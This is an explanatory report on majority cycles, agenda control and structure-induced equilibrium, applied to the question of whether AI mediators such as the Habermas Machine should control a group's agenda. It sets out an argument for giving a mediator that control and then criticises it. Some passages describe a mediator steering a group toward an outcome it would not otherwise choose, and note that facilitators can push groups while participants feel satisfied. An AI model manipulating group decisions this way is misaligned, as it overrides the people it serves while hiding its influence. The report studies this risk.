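# Structure-induced equilibrium and the case for giving AI mediators control of the agenda

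## Majority cycles, agendas and the argument for a mediator in control

A structure-induced equilibrium is a decision that stays in place under majority voting, even though a majority would prefer something else, because the rules prevent anyone who wants that alternative from proposing it. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle introduced the idea in 1979 to explain how legislatures reach settled decisions when the mathematics of majority voting suggests that they shouldn't.

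Groups have since begun to experiment with AI mediators, systems that turn a group's views into options or draft texts for the group to judge. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, in which people write down their opinions and a language model drafts statements that they might all accept. Majority voting may be unstable without limits on what people may propose. Whether the mediator should therefore control those limits, by choosing the options, setting their order and ending the voting, depends on where the instability comes from.

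### A cycle with three voters

Three people have to choose one of three options, and they rank them like this:

| | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter ranks the options consistently, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle, known as a majority cycle. The group therefore has no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. The term honours the Marquis de Condorcet, who noticed such cycles in the eighteenth century. According to Palfrey's *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, a memoir of the theorist who later showed how common cycles are, they looked so unlikely that for years they remained a curiosity.

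Suppose the group holds two votes, and the loser of the first drops out. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the winner, even though every vote is an honest majority vote.

### A town with two budgets

Most groups have far more than three options. Suppose a town must set its yearly spending on parks and buses, where (3,1) means $3 million for parks and $1 million for buses. Of the three voters, Ann wants (0,0), Ben wants (6,2) and Cal wants (2,6).

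Political scientists call these the voters' ideal points, and they treat every possible budget as a point on a plane with one axis per issue. Each voter prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to their ideal point in a straight line. This is a simplification, because real people may care much more about buses than about parks, but it makes preferences easy to check with a ruler.

Let (2,2) be the status quo, the budget that stays in force if the town adopts nothing else. These are the distances from each voter's ideal point to three budgets:

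| Budget | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 2.83 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| (3,3) | 4.24 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (3.5,1) | 3.64 | 2.69 | 5.22 |

Somebody proposes (3,3), and it beats (2,2) because Ben and Cal are both nearer to it. Somebody else proposes (3.5,1), which beats (3,3) with the votes of Ann and Ben. Then somebody proposes (2,2) again, and it beats (3.5,1) with the votes of Ann and Cal. After three votes, each won two to one, the town is back at (2,2).

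The win set of an option x, written W(x), is the set of all options that a majority prefers to x. A budget is in the win set of (2,2) if it is less than 4 from both Ben and Cal, or if it is less than 2.83 from Ann and less than 4 from either Ben or Cal. Three different majorities can therefore overturn (2,2), and they favor moving the budget in different directions. An option with an empty win set would be safe even under open majority rule, where anyone may propose any alternative at any time, but the town has no such option.

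### What Plott and McKelvey proved

The majority cycle appears only when there is a second issue. If the town voted on parks alone, the three ideal points would be 0, 2 and 6, and Cal's 2 would beat any other level in a majority vote. Ann and Cal would block any increase, and Ben and Cal would block any cut. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's ideal point wins whenever an odd number of voters decide a single issue and each voter likes options less the further they are from their own ideal.

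In 1967 Charles Plott identified the strict conditions needed for the same stability with more issues. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) gives the result for two issues and an odd number of voters who judge options by distance, no two of them with the same ideal point. An option is then unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the ideal points in each pair lie on exactly opposite sides of it. With three voters, all three ideal points must therefore lie on one straight line. The ideal points of Ann, Ben and Cal form a triangle, so they have no unbeaten option. Even a group that meets the condition can lose its stable option as soon as one voter's ideal point moves slightly off the line.

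A larger electorate does not solve the problem. In *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) extended Plott's theorem to a continuous distribution of voters and found that equilibrium still requires balance: the share of voters who want to move in any range of directions must equal the share who want to move in the opposite range.

Usually, every option loses a majority vote to some other option. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that when this happens and voters judge options by distance, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended this result to nearly any continuous preferences, provided that no two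 voters' preferences coincide locally. The chain can even end at an option that everybody likes less than some available alternative.

That sounds impossible, but the town can do it in four votes. Start at (2,2).

1. (5,5) beats (2,2), with Ben and Cal in favour.
2. (7,0) beats (5,5), with Ann and Ben in favour. Ann barely prefers it, at a distance of 7.00 against 7.07.
3. (0,0) beats (7,0), with Ann and Cal in favour.
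4. (7,7) beats (0,0), with Ben and Cal in favour.

A majority approved every step, yet all three voters like the town's new budget less than the one it started with. Ann's distance has grown from 2.83 to 9.90, and Ben's and Cal's from 4.00 to 5.10. As Palfrey points out, McKelvey's proof was constructive, so it contained a method that a clever agenda setter could use to steer a committee.

Even when a chain exists, a group may not follow it. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out the conditions the setter needs, all of which held in the town's four votes. The setter has to know everyone's preferences. Voters have to act on tiny differences, as Ann does in the second vote. They also have to vote without looking ahead. If the town had published the whole agenda beforehand, Ann would have done better to vote against (0,0), her own ideal point,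 because (0,0) goes on to lose to (7,7) while (7,0) would have survived. The status quo has to come up first. Parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally puts it last, and there (2,2) would have beaten (7,7) by three votes to none. The setter also has to be free to make as many proposals as the route requires, however widely they differ. Feld and colleagues argue that a route away from the centre of opinion will usually be impractically long or move back and forth across the space, and that this gets worse the closer the voters come to Plott's balance.

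Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, accepted that majority rule is "almost always in disequilibrium" unless one restricts preferences artificially. They noted that some colleagues thought this ruled out a science of politics, while others were less concerned. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, still begin from the contrast between the instability that theory predicts and the apparent stability of most majority voting. Shepsle attributed this stability to real institutions, which restrict what people may propose.

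### The four parts of agenda control

Feld and colleagues use "agenda control" to mean the influence one agent has by deciding which alternatives come to a vote and in what order. An AI mediator could also decide which issues are bundled into one proposal and when the voting ends, so it makes sense to count four parts of agenda control: options, order, bundles and stopping. In the town example, each can change the result even if no voter's preferences change.

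Suppose (3,3) is in force and the town will consider one proposal. Ann and Ben would vote to pass (3.5,1), and Ann and Cal would vote to pass (1,3.5), so whoever picks the proposal decides whether the town favours parks or buses. The order of votes also matters because, as with A, B and C earlier, the last option to enter the voting in a cycle of three wins.

Bundling is less obvious. At (2,2), a proposal to raise only parks to 3 fails because Ann and Cal oppose it, and a proposal to raise only buses to 3 fails because Ann and Ben oppose it. A proposal that combines the two increases passes, because Ben and Cal each accept the increase they dislike to get the one they want. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that an agenda setter can gain by tying the current issue to other issues, even ones already settled exactly as the setter wishes.

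The outcome also depends on when the chair closes the meeting. The town ends up with (3,3) if the chair closes it after the first vote of the cycle, (3.5,1) after the second, and (2,2) again after the third. Ali and colleagues argue that a setter who faces no natural deadline benefits from inventing an excuse for one.

Any procedure has to settle these four matters. A group can settle them with a rule fixed beforehand, or leave them to somebody's discretion case by case.

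| Part of agenda control | Settled by a rule | Left to a mediator's discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Each member may file one proposal | The mediator picks which drafts the group sees |
| Order | Proposals come up in an order drawn by lot | The mediator picks what comes next |
| Bundles | Each proposal may change one issue only | The mediator decides which issues go together |
| Stopping | Voting ends after three rounds | The mediator ends it when the result seems good enough |

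A mediator that writes the list of proposals can have more or less discretion. It might have to publish the whole list before the first vote, which Ali and colleagues call a fixed agenda. Or it might choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, which they call real-time agenda control.

Rules are not neutral either. A rule that allows one proposal a year favours whoever gets to make it. But people can read a rule, argue about it before they know whom it will help, and expect it to bind next year's proposals as well as this year's. They can't do these things with a decision the mediator makes in the middle of the voting.

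### The coherence case

This report calls the argument for a mediator in control the coherence case. It applies legislative theory to AI, but it should not be credited to Shepsle, who wrote about legislatures, or to the other theorists whose results it uses. The strongest version of the argument is as follows.

1. Groups that turn to an AI mediator usually have several connected issues to decide, and their members' ideal points do not balance in the way that Plott's theorem requires.
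2. So whatever option is in force, a majority prefers some other option, and chains of majority votes connect almost all the options with each other.
3. In ordinary committees this rarely shows, because drafting takes effort and nobody knows exactly what everyone wants. An AI mediator removes both obstacles.
4. Under open majority rule, a group with such a mediator will therefore cycle, revise without end or, if it splits the decision into pieces to escape, adopt a package that does not fit together.
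5. Only limits on the agenda can prevent this.
6. Rules fixed beforehand are too blunt for the job, because nobody can know in advance which issues will hang together or when further discussion will stop being useful.
7. A mediator that has taken in every member's views can judge both, and can do so competently and without ends of its own.
8. The group should therefore give the mediator discretion over options, order, bundles and stopping.

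The fourth premise contains three separate predictions. A group that cycles returns to something it has already rejected, as the town does with (2,2). Endless revision need not return to anything, because each draft can be new and still have a majority for changing it.

The third failure is a package (a set of decisions on several issues that take effect together) whose parts are incompatible. Suppose a city with three councillors cannot afford both a new park and a new bus line without raising taxes. One councillor wants the park and no tax rise, another wants the bus line and no tax rise, and the third wants both projects and the tax rise to fund them. If they vote on each question separately, the park and the bus line each pass two to one, and the tax rise fails two to one. The council has then approved two projects that the city cannot fund together, even though each councillor's own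 plan was workable. *The Condorcet set*, a paper on majority voting over connected propositions, shows that whenever separate majorities contradict each other like this, a group that takes the questions in sequence and keeps its decisions consistent will get a result that depends on the sequence, so whoever sets the order again has power over the result.

Only the second premise is a theorem, and it holds only where the first does. The third is the most interesting, since it gives a plausible reason to expect trouble from AI mediators that human committees have mostly avoided. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine produces its statements in seconds, where human mediators needed several minutes, and that it predicts how each member would rank them. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that generative AI can draw on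 a practically infinite set of statements. A mediator with that many rival proposals, and a good guess at who would vote for each, has much of what McKelvey's agenda setter needed. But this counts against the conclusion as well as for it. A mediator that could help keep a group cycling among proposals could also, once in control of the agenda, lead the group to an outcome it would not otherwise have chosen, and only the seventh premise rules this out.

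The evidence for that premise is mixed. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with a large language model (LLM) as facilitator picked the correct candidate 56.5% of the time (26 of 46 groups in each of two versions), against 32.6% for groups on their own. That is a large improvement, but the task had a right answer, while Ann, Ben and Cal are choosing among budgets that each suit some of them better than others. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups did a task closer to theirs, dividing money among charities. Participants could feel that the process had improved, and the facilitator could push the group in a particular direction, but the aggregate outcomes showed no effect. If people can be satisfied with a process while the facilitator is steering it, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the mediator has no ends of its own.

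The sixth premise is more demanding than it first seems. Even if a group needs limits on its agenda, it doesn't follow that anyone needs discretion over them. The town could end its cycle by drawing lots for who may propose a budget and then holding one final vote, though it might well get a poor budget. Anyone who wants to put the mediator in charge has to show that every workable rule does badly enough to justify the risk of giving it that discretion.

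## How limits on proposals make a majority outcome stable

In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why legislatures are so stable. The theorems of Plott and McKelvey suggested that a legislature should keep overturning its own decisions. Tullock observed that real legislatures pass acts without much delay, and that the acts then "remain unchanged for very long periods of time". LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011), a blog post on the study of institutions, quotes this passage and adds an example. American politicians were promising that a new majority in Congress would repeal the recent health care law. If the decisions of Congress depended only on the preferences of its 535 members, each new majority would undo the last one's work. In practice, repeal efforts rarely succeed.

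Tullock's own explanation was that legislators bargain and trade votes. He later wrote in *Why no cycles* (2000) that most acts come out of private negotiations, which produce a bill that no ordinary alternative could beat. This does not seem to avoid the problem McKelvey identified. If every option loses to some other option, so does the negotiated bill, and the people left out of the deal have good reason to look for one that beats it.

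Shepsle and his colleague Barry Weingast replied to Tullock in 1981 that legislatures are stable because their rules restrict what members may propose, and so restrict the deals they can make. They argued that bargaining itself does not explain the stability.

### Committees, jurisdictions and amendments

Shepsle had prepared this reply in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979). He complained that nearly thirty years of research had produced voting models with hardly any institutions, and he added three. A committee system sorts the members into groups. A jurisdictional arrangement gives each committee its own issues. An amendment control rule limits how far the whole legislature can change what a committee sends it. These terms come from legislatures, but Shepsle held that the concepts apply to many kinds of organisation, so it is fair to apply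 them to a town with three voters.

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1986), in *Rules, Subjurisdictional Choice, and Congressional Outcomes*, distinguish three kinds of amendment rule. Under a closed rule, nobody may amend the committee's bill. Under an open rule, anyone may offer a germane amendment, meaning one that concerns the bill's subject. A modified rule permits only amendments approved beforehand.

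Suppose the town makes Ben its parks committee and Cal its bus committee, with a closed rule, and the budget stands at (3,3). Ben wants more money for parks, but Ann and Cal would vote that down. Ann and Cal want less, but only Ben can propose a change to parks, and he doesn't want a cut. The same is true of the bus budget, where only Cal can propose a change. Under open majority rule (3,3) lost to (3.5,1), but here nobody can propose (3.5,1) because it changes both issues at once. Every other budget that gives each service between $2 million and $6 million would also stay in place.

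### The definition

Let x be the option in force, and let s stand for any group that can make proposals. It may be a committee, a single member or everybody together. Write g_s(x) for the set of options that s may propose while x is in force, and P_s(x) for the part of that set that s prefers to x. W(x) is again the win set of x. Then x is a structure-induced equilibrium if

W(x) ∩ P_s(x) = ∅ for every s.

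An option can replace x only if it is in order, somebody entitled to propose it wants it, and a majority votes for it. The formula means that no option meets all three conditions.

Open majority rule almost always fails this test. Under this rule, each voter counts as a group, and g_s(x) contains every option for every voter. If W(x) contains some option y, a majority prefers y to x, and any member of that majority may propose y and wants to. The two sets then overlap at y, so x is not stable. Therefore x is stable only if its win set is empty, which Plott showed to be rare.

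The rules don't change W(x). Ben and Cal still prefer (3,3) to (2,2), and Ann and Ben still prefer (3.5,1) to (3,3), whatever procedure the town adopts. The majority preferences still form a cycle, but the voting doesn't have to follow it.

It also follows from the definition that if a town removes options from what some group may propose, every budget that was stable before remains stable, because shrinking P_s(x) cannot create a new overlap. A town that forbids all proposals makes every budget stable, including (7,7), which Ann, Ben and Cal all like less than (2,2). A rule should therefore be judged more by which outcomes it makes stable, and whether the group can reach a good one, than by whether it makes some outcome stable.

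### One issue at a time

The town doesn't need committees to escape its cycle. It can let anyone make proposals, provided that each proposal changes only one issue. At (2,2) there are then four directions in which somebody could try to move the budget:

| Proposed change to (2,2) | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| More for parks | Ben | Ann, Cal |
| Less for parks | Ann | Ben, Cal |
| More for buses | Cal | Ann, Ben |
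| Less for buses | Ann | Ben, Cal |

Every change to a single issue loses two to one, except for a few so large that they lose three to none. The budget (3,3) would still win if the town voted on it, but it is out of order because it changes both issues. The town can't get there in two steps either, because each increase fails on its own.

This follows from applying Black's result about the middle voter to parks and buses separately. The voters' ideal levels are 0, 2 and 6 for both, so the median is 2 on each. No other budget is stable, because if either item is at another level, a proposal to set it at 2 wins. From (7,7), the town reaches (2,2) in two votes. Ann and Cal cut parks to 2, and Ann and Ben cut buses to 2.

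Shepsle's result is more general than this example. It requires each committee to handle a single issue, amendments to stay within that issue, and each voter to like options less the further they are, in either direction, from the voter's preferred level on that issue. Preferences don't have to depend on exact distances.

They do have to agree on what counts as one issue. Suppose the town defines its two issues as the total budget and the gap between them, parks minus buses, so that each proposal may change only the total or only the gap. Ann wants a total of 0, while Ben and Cal both want 8, so the median is 8. Ann wants a gap of 0, Ben wants 4 and Cal wants −4, so the median is 0. A total of 8 and a gap of 0 give (4,4). That budget is just as stable under the new rule as (2,2) was under the old one, and it costs twice as much. Whoever defines the issues therefore has a large influence on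 the result, even though both rules are fixed, public and open to every voter, and nobody has any discretion once the voting starts.

### Dividing the question

The statistician Kadane proved a version of the median result before Shepsle. In *On division of the question* (1972), he started from a rule in *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual of procedure. If a motion combines independent resolutions on different subjects, any member can insist that the meeting vote on them separately. Kadane asked what happens when a meeting applies this rule to amendments.

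He assumed that voters have separable preferences, which means that what a voter wants on one issue doesn't depend on what happens on the others. He also assumed that they vote for whichever option they prefer, without trading votes or looking ahead. He then took the median position on each issue and called the resulting package P*. In the town, P* is (2,2).

Without division, P* has only a modest advantage. If any package beats all the others, it is P*. If none does, P* belongs to a cycle of packages that each beat every package outside the cycle. But Kadane points out that the cycle can include every possible package, in which case belonging to it doesn't distinguish P*. With automatic division of amendments, P* is the only package that defeats every amendment, and a series of successful amendments leads to it from any starting point.

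Kadane uses a committee of three to show why it matters whether division is automatic. One proposal would take a dollar from the first member and give 30 cents to each of the other two. Two more proposals would do the same to the second and third members. Each proposal passes two to one. When all three have passed, each member has paid a dollar and received 60 cents, so everybody is 40 cents worse off than if the committee had done nothing. All three members would support an amendment to drop all the proposals. Under automatic division they can't vote on it, because it changes three issues, and any attempt to drop a single proposal fails two to one. Kadane suggests that the committee might do best to adjourn. Under the ordinary rule, a member has to ask for the division, and here nobody would, so they could vote on the amendment as a whole.

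Allowing exceptions to the rules by unanimous vote would solve this committee's problem without bringing back the town's cycle, because no step in that cycle had unanimous support. Exceptions that need fewer votes are riskier. Shepsle and Weingast noted that Congress can suspend its rules by a special majority, and that if a simple majority could do it, the result would be the same as open majority rule. In a town of three, a two-thirds requirement gives no more protection than a simple majority, since both take two votes. William Riker raised the broader objection that a group may cycle over its rules as well.

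Kadane also collected evidence from nine American states that put constitutional revisions to their voters between 1967 and 1969. Five states submitted a single package, and all five packages failed. The other four split their revisions into 37 parts, of which 35 passed. Kadane's explanation is that most voters wanted reform but a few strongly opposed each provision, and a single package united all these opponents against it. In the town, bundling instead helps (3,3) to pass. There are only nine cases, and the states chose how to submit their revisions, so something else about them may explain part of the difference. The results are consistent with the view that bundling can decide a vote, but they can't show whether bundling prevents cycles.

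### Other limits on proposals

Shepsle and Weingast's 1981 paper covered several other devices. Two of them concern bills full of local projects, and a small example shows how differently they can work. Suppose a council has five districts. Each district wants a project that is worth $150,000 to it and costs $100,000, and all five districts share the cost of every project equally. The net gain to each district, in thousands of dollars, is then:

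| Projects in the bill | A district with a project | A district without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | 130 | −20 |
| Three | 90 | −60 |
| All five | 50 | – |

Under open majority rule, the council ends up back where it started. All five districts prefer five projects to none, but Districts 1, 2 and 3 prefer a bill with only their own three. District 1 then joins Districts 4 and 5 to cut that bill to District 1's project alone, which saves Districts 4 and 5 money. The other four districts then cancel that project, leaving none.

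One way to stop the cycle is a take-it-or-leave-it vote, in which the council can accept or reject an omnibus bill with all five projects but nobody may amend it. The bill passes unanimously because each district gains $50,000. Another way is to apply the one-issue rule, so that each amendment can add or remove only a single project. Removing a project from the omnibus bill saves four districts $20,000 each, so the amendment passes four to one, and the same happens with each remaining project until none are left. Adding one back fails by four votes to one. Both rules end the cycle, but the one-issue rule, which gave the town a moderate budget, leaves every district here $50,000 worse off than it would be under the omnibus bill.

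A ban on small changes can also make an outcome stable. Tullock argued in 1967 that in a large electorate the cycles would be confined to options close together near the centre of opinion, so a rule against very small amendments would end them. That is plausible when the voters' ideal points are close to Plott's balance, because win sets are then thin. The rule doesn't help the town much, because the budget (2,2) loses to some budgets almost as far away as (6,6). Even the town's safest budget, about (2.76,2.76), would be stable only if the town banned every change of less than about $3.5 million, measured in a straight line. The whole budget is about $5.5 million, so this would come close to banning change altogether.

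The town could also have avoided (7,7) by putting the status quo last, against whatever survived the earlier votes. The final outcome would then have to be either the status quo or something in its win set. But majority voting can still cycle within that win set. The budgets (3.2,2.6), (2.5,3.1) and (3.2,3.4) all beat the status quo of (2,2), yet the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. A late vote on the status quo limits how bad the result can be for a majority, but something else still has to end the voting on amendments.

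The simplest limit is to let only one person, say Ann, propose budgets. Ann prefers no other budget to (0,0), so P_Ann(0,0) is empty and (0,0) is stable, even though Ben and Cal would both rather have (2,2) or (3,3). It is also the only stable budget, because from any other budget Ann can find a change that she and either Ben or Cal would support.

| Who may propose what | Stable budget | Distance from Ann, Ben and Cal |
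|---|---|---|
| Anyone, any budget | None | – |
| Anyone, parks or buses | (2,2) | 2.83, 4.00, 4.00 |
| Anyone, the total or the gap | (4,4) | 5.66, 2.83, 2.83 |
| Only Ann, any budget | (0,0) | 0, 6.32, 6.32 |

A sole proposer need not be a voter. If the town hired an outsider who wanted (7,7) and let only that person make proposals, (7,7) would be stable too. So would every budget on the straight line from (4,4) to (7,7), since no budget the outsider prefers would win a majority against it. A sole proposer's ideal point is always stable, wherever it lies. This matters for the coherence case because a mediator with sole control could point to a settled outcome whether or not it had served the group.

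### Cycles inside an issue, and issues that are linked

Weingast, in *Shepsle and Weingast Corpus, Including Three Unpublished Papers from 1980-1981*, recalls that theorists once doubted whether structure-induced equilibria exist, "though no longer so". They do exist in the cases Shepsle described, but Douglas Dion showed in 1992 that they may not exist under weaker assumptions. The assumptions are therefore worth relaxing one at a time.

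One condition is that voters can arrange the options on each issue along a line, where each voter has a favorite point and likes options less the farther they are from it on either side. Budgets usually work like this, but the location of a new park may not. If the town has to choose between sites A, B and C, and its voters rank them as in the three-voter cycle described earlier, no site beats both of the others. A one-issue rule can't help, because the site is already one issue. Kadane's appendix covers this case. Division of the question still leads the group to packages made of the strongest positions on each issue, but the group can keep moving among those positions if they form a cycle, so the town would settle its budget but continue to argue about the site.

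Kadane also calls separability essential to his argument. Suppose that the town's voters have the same ideal points as before, but now each of them wants 50 cents less for one service for every extra dollar that the other receives. In symbols, a voter with ideal point (a,b) wants to make

(p − a)² + (q − b)² + (p − a)(q − b)

as small as possible, where p is the parks budget and q is the bus budget. Cal's ideal is still (2,6), but if buses get only $2 million, Cal would want $4 million for parks.

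A stable budget still exists, but it has moved from (2,2) to about (3.33,3.33). Cal is still the middle voter on parks and wants to spend 5 − q/2 on them, while Ben is still the middle voter on buses and wants to spend 5 − p/2 on those. Only the new budget satisfies both. If the town starts from (2,2) and votes on each service in turn, it raises parks to 4 and buses to 3, then cuts parks to 3.5, raises buses to 3.25, and so on. The changes keep shrinking but never stop. A ban on small changes would prevent this mild form of endless revision. If every change had to be at least half a million dollars, the voting would end at (3.5,3).

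### Trading votes

In the original example, without linked issues, Ben and Cal both prefer (3,3) to (2,2). The one-issue rule stops them from voting on (3,3) directly, but Cal could agree to vote for more parks if Ben votes for more buses. Kadane's assumption of honest voting rules out such deals. This matters because the deal would overturn the median.

Ben and Cal might not manage the trade, though. Suppose the parks vote comes first and Cal votes as he promised. The budget is now (3,2), 3.00 from Ben's ideal. If Ben keeps his promise too, it moves to (3,3), 3.16 away. Ben does better by breaking his promise, and that leaves Cal 4.12 from his ideal, which is worse than the 4.00 he started with. If Cal sees this coming, he won't agree to the trade. Even if both keep their word, Cal can gain the next day by voting with Ann to put parks back to 2.

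Shepsle and Weingast rejected Tullock's explanation for two reasons. Businesses that sign a contract can go to court, but legislators who trade votes have no comparable protection. An agreement that covered every later amendment would also take a great deal of work to write. A standing rule takes less work when the same kind of problem keeps coming up.

Even enforceable trades wouldn't produce stability. Kadane notes that there is a cycle when a package passes but each of its parts would fail alone. In the town, (3,3) beats (2,2), (2,3) beats (3,3) because Ann and Cal want less for parks, and (2,2) beats (2,3) because Ann and Ben want less for buses. If Ben and Cal could make a binding deal for (3,3), Ann could also offer Ben one for (3.5,1).

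An AI mediator could weaken this argument. Shepsle and Weingast relied on vote trades being difficult to write and enforce. A system that drafted conditional promises and automatically cast the promised votes would remove both obstacles, so a one-issue rule would protect the group less well than it protects a legislature. The group could address this by refusing to let the system enforce trades.

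### Voters who look ahead

In 1981, Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay asked what happens to structure-induced equilibria when voters correctly foresee later votes. If preferences in the town are separable, looking ahead makes no difference. Buses will get $2 million whatever happens to parks, so nobody has a reason to vote differently on parks.

When issues are linked, the order of the votes can change the result. Take the preferences in the formula above, and suppose the town holds one final vote on parks and then one final vote on buses. The voters can foresee that the bus vote will give 5 − p/2, the level Ben wants. Given that, Ann does best with nothing for parks, Cal with 2 and Ben with 6, so parks get 2 and buses get 4. If the bus vote comes first, the same reasoning gives (4,2). Whoever sets the order can therefore choose between the two results, even though the voters foresee them.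 Neither result would last if the town could reopen the first vote. At (2,4), for example, Ben and Cal would both vote to raise parks to 3.

The equilibrium may disappear if the outcome of the later vote depends on the earlier one in a way that makes a voter prefer both a low and a high level of parks to anything in between. Black's result then no longer applies to the parks vote, which can produce a cycle.

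Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, concluded that the way a group builds its agenda limits what a majority can end up with, even when every voter acts fully strategically.

### Committees that look ahead

Shepsle's original committees had no foresight either. As Gilligan and Krehbiel explain, committee members sent bills to the full legislature without considering what it would do with them. Suppose again that Ben is the parks committee and Cal is the bus committee, but now with an open rule, so that the others may amend a parks bill as long as their amendments concern only parks. At (3,3), Ben, lacking foresight, proposes more for parks. Ann and Cal amend the bill to set parks at 2, and it passes, leaving Ben worse off than if he had proposed nothing.

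If Ben does look ahead, he will open the subject of parks only when he prefers $2 million to the current level. His ideal is $6 million, so he will keep the subject closed whenever parks have between $2 million and $10 million. Cal does the same with buses. Foresight therefore makes many more budgets stable, including (7,7). That budget is 5.10 from Ben's ideal, but if he lets the others cut parks to 2, the budget becomes (2,7), which is 6.40 from his ideal. Cal has the same problem with buses. All three voters prefer (2,2), which they would reach if both subjects came up, but the town stays at (7,7) because Ben and Cal each do better by keeping their own subject closed.

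Krehbiel, in *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress*, extended Shepsle's theory to committees that respond to the preferences of non-members, and argued that it still helps to explain how Congress stabilises its decisions. Judging by the town example, such committees are likely to produce too much stability, and the obvious remedy is to let other people bypass them. Shepsle and Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, point out that members of Congress often can. They can use a discharge petition to take a bill out of committee, and they can amend what a committee proposes, so the powers to propose and to refuse are not enough to make a committee strong. If Ann and Cal could force a vote on parks, and Ann and Ben could force one on buses, the town would soon be back at (2,2).

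A committee with two issues can also protect itself by choosing what to bundle. Gilligan and Krehbiel treat the committee and the full legislature as one voter each. Suppose, with numbers like the town's, that the legislature's ideal is (2,2), the committee's ideal is (4,6) and the status quo is (3,2). The legislature may amend the parks figure in a bill but not the bus figure.

If the committee sends a bill about parks alone, the legislature amends it to its own ideal, (2,2), which is further from the committee's ideal than the status quo is. The committee can prevent this by adding $3.1 million for buses to the bill. The best amended version for the legislature is then (2,3.1), which is 1.1 from its ideal, while the status quo is only 1.0 away. The legislature rejects the bill in any form, so the status quo survives. Gilligan and Krehbiel call this an obstructive bundle. The committee can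 do better by proposing (2,2.9). This passes because it is only 0.9 from the legislature's ideal, and the committee also prefers it to the status quo.

They tested the theory on a 1974 bill in Congress to change the taxation of oil and gas companies. If procedure affects results, news about the amendment rule or about how the bill was bundled should have changed oil and gas share prices, and prices moved as the model predicted. This is good evidence that investors expected the rules to matter, but it comes from one bill and doesn't test whether rules prevent cycles.

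### Committees with several issues

Gilligan and Krehbiel treated the committee as a single voter because majority voting inside a committee can cycle too. If Ann, Ben and Cal all sit on a committee that handles both parks and buses, and any of them may propose anything, the committee has the same cycle as the town. Theorists could avoid this by assuming that a chair decides everything or that all the members want the same thing. Gilligan and Krehbiel admit that neither assumption describes Congress well, but they knew of no alternative for committees that handle more than one issue.

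In *The Existence of Institutional Equilibria and the Possibility of Manipulation*, Fain proposes another fix, in which the chair picks a straight line through the status quo and the committee must choose a point on it. This reduces a choice about several issues to a choice along one line, and Fain shows that structure-induced equilibria then always exist in the settings he studies.

The chair has considerable influence through the choice of line. From (2,2), a line along which parks and buses rise by equal amounts leads the committee to (4,4). A line that adds $2 for parks for every $1 for buses leads to (3.6,2.8), and a line that changes only parks leaves the budget where it is. If the chair could pick a new line at every meeting, the committee could even return to where it started. From (4,4), a parks-only line leads to (2,4), and a buses-only line then leads back to (2,2). A chair with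 settled preferences would eventually stop, but one who chose the lines for other reasons might not.

A standing rule can set the line instead of a chair. If the rule required spending on parks and buses to always rise or fall by the same amount, the town would move from (2,2) to (4,4) in one vote and stay there.

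## Where agenda control sits inside an AI mediator

Under the coherence case, a group would hand over all four parts of agenda control together. The Habermas Machine, one of the most thoroughly documented AI mediators, splits them between software, which writes every proposal, and preset rules, which determine how votes are counted and when the process stops.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system is old by AI standards, since both of its models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, but the paper documents each step closely enough to show who decides what.

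### One question from start to finish

Suppose five people have to say whether voting should be compulsory, as one group in the experiments did.

1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private.
2. A generative model reads the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
3. A smaller model, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The system treats these predictions as votes in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the drafting and the election until it has four winners.
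5. The members rank the four winners, and the same counting rule picks one.
6. Each member writes a private critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to produce a revised set in the same way, and the members rank those too.
7. Each member says whether they prefer the best revised statement or the best original one.

The process takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to one another. Tessler and colleagues call it caucus mediation, after human mediators who meet each side privately before proposing a settlement.

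| Decision | Who makes it | Fixed before the group starts? |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to discuss | The researchers | Yes |
| What the drafts contain | The generative model | No |
| How each member would rank the drafts | The reward model | No |
| How to turn rankings into a winner | The designers | Yes |
| Which of the four surviving drafts goes forward | The members | No |
| What to do about the critiques | Both models | No |
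| How many rounds to hold | The designers | Yes |
| Whether the revised text is better | The members | No |

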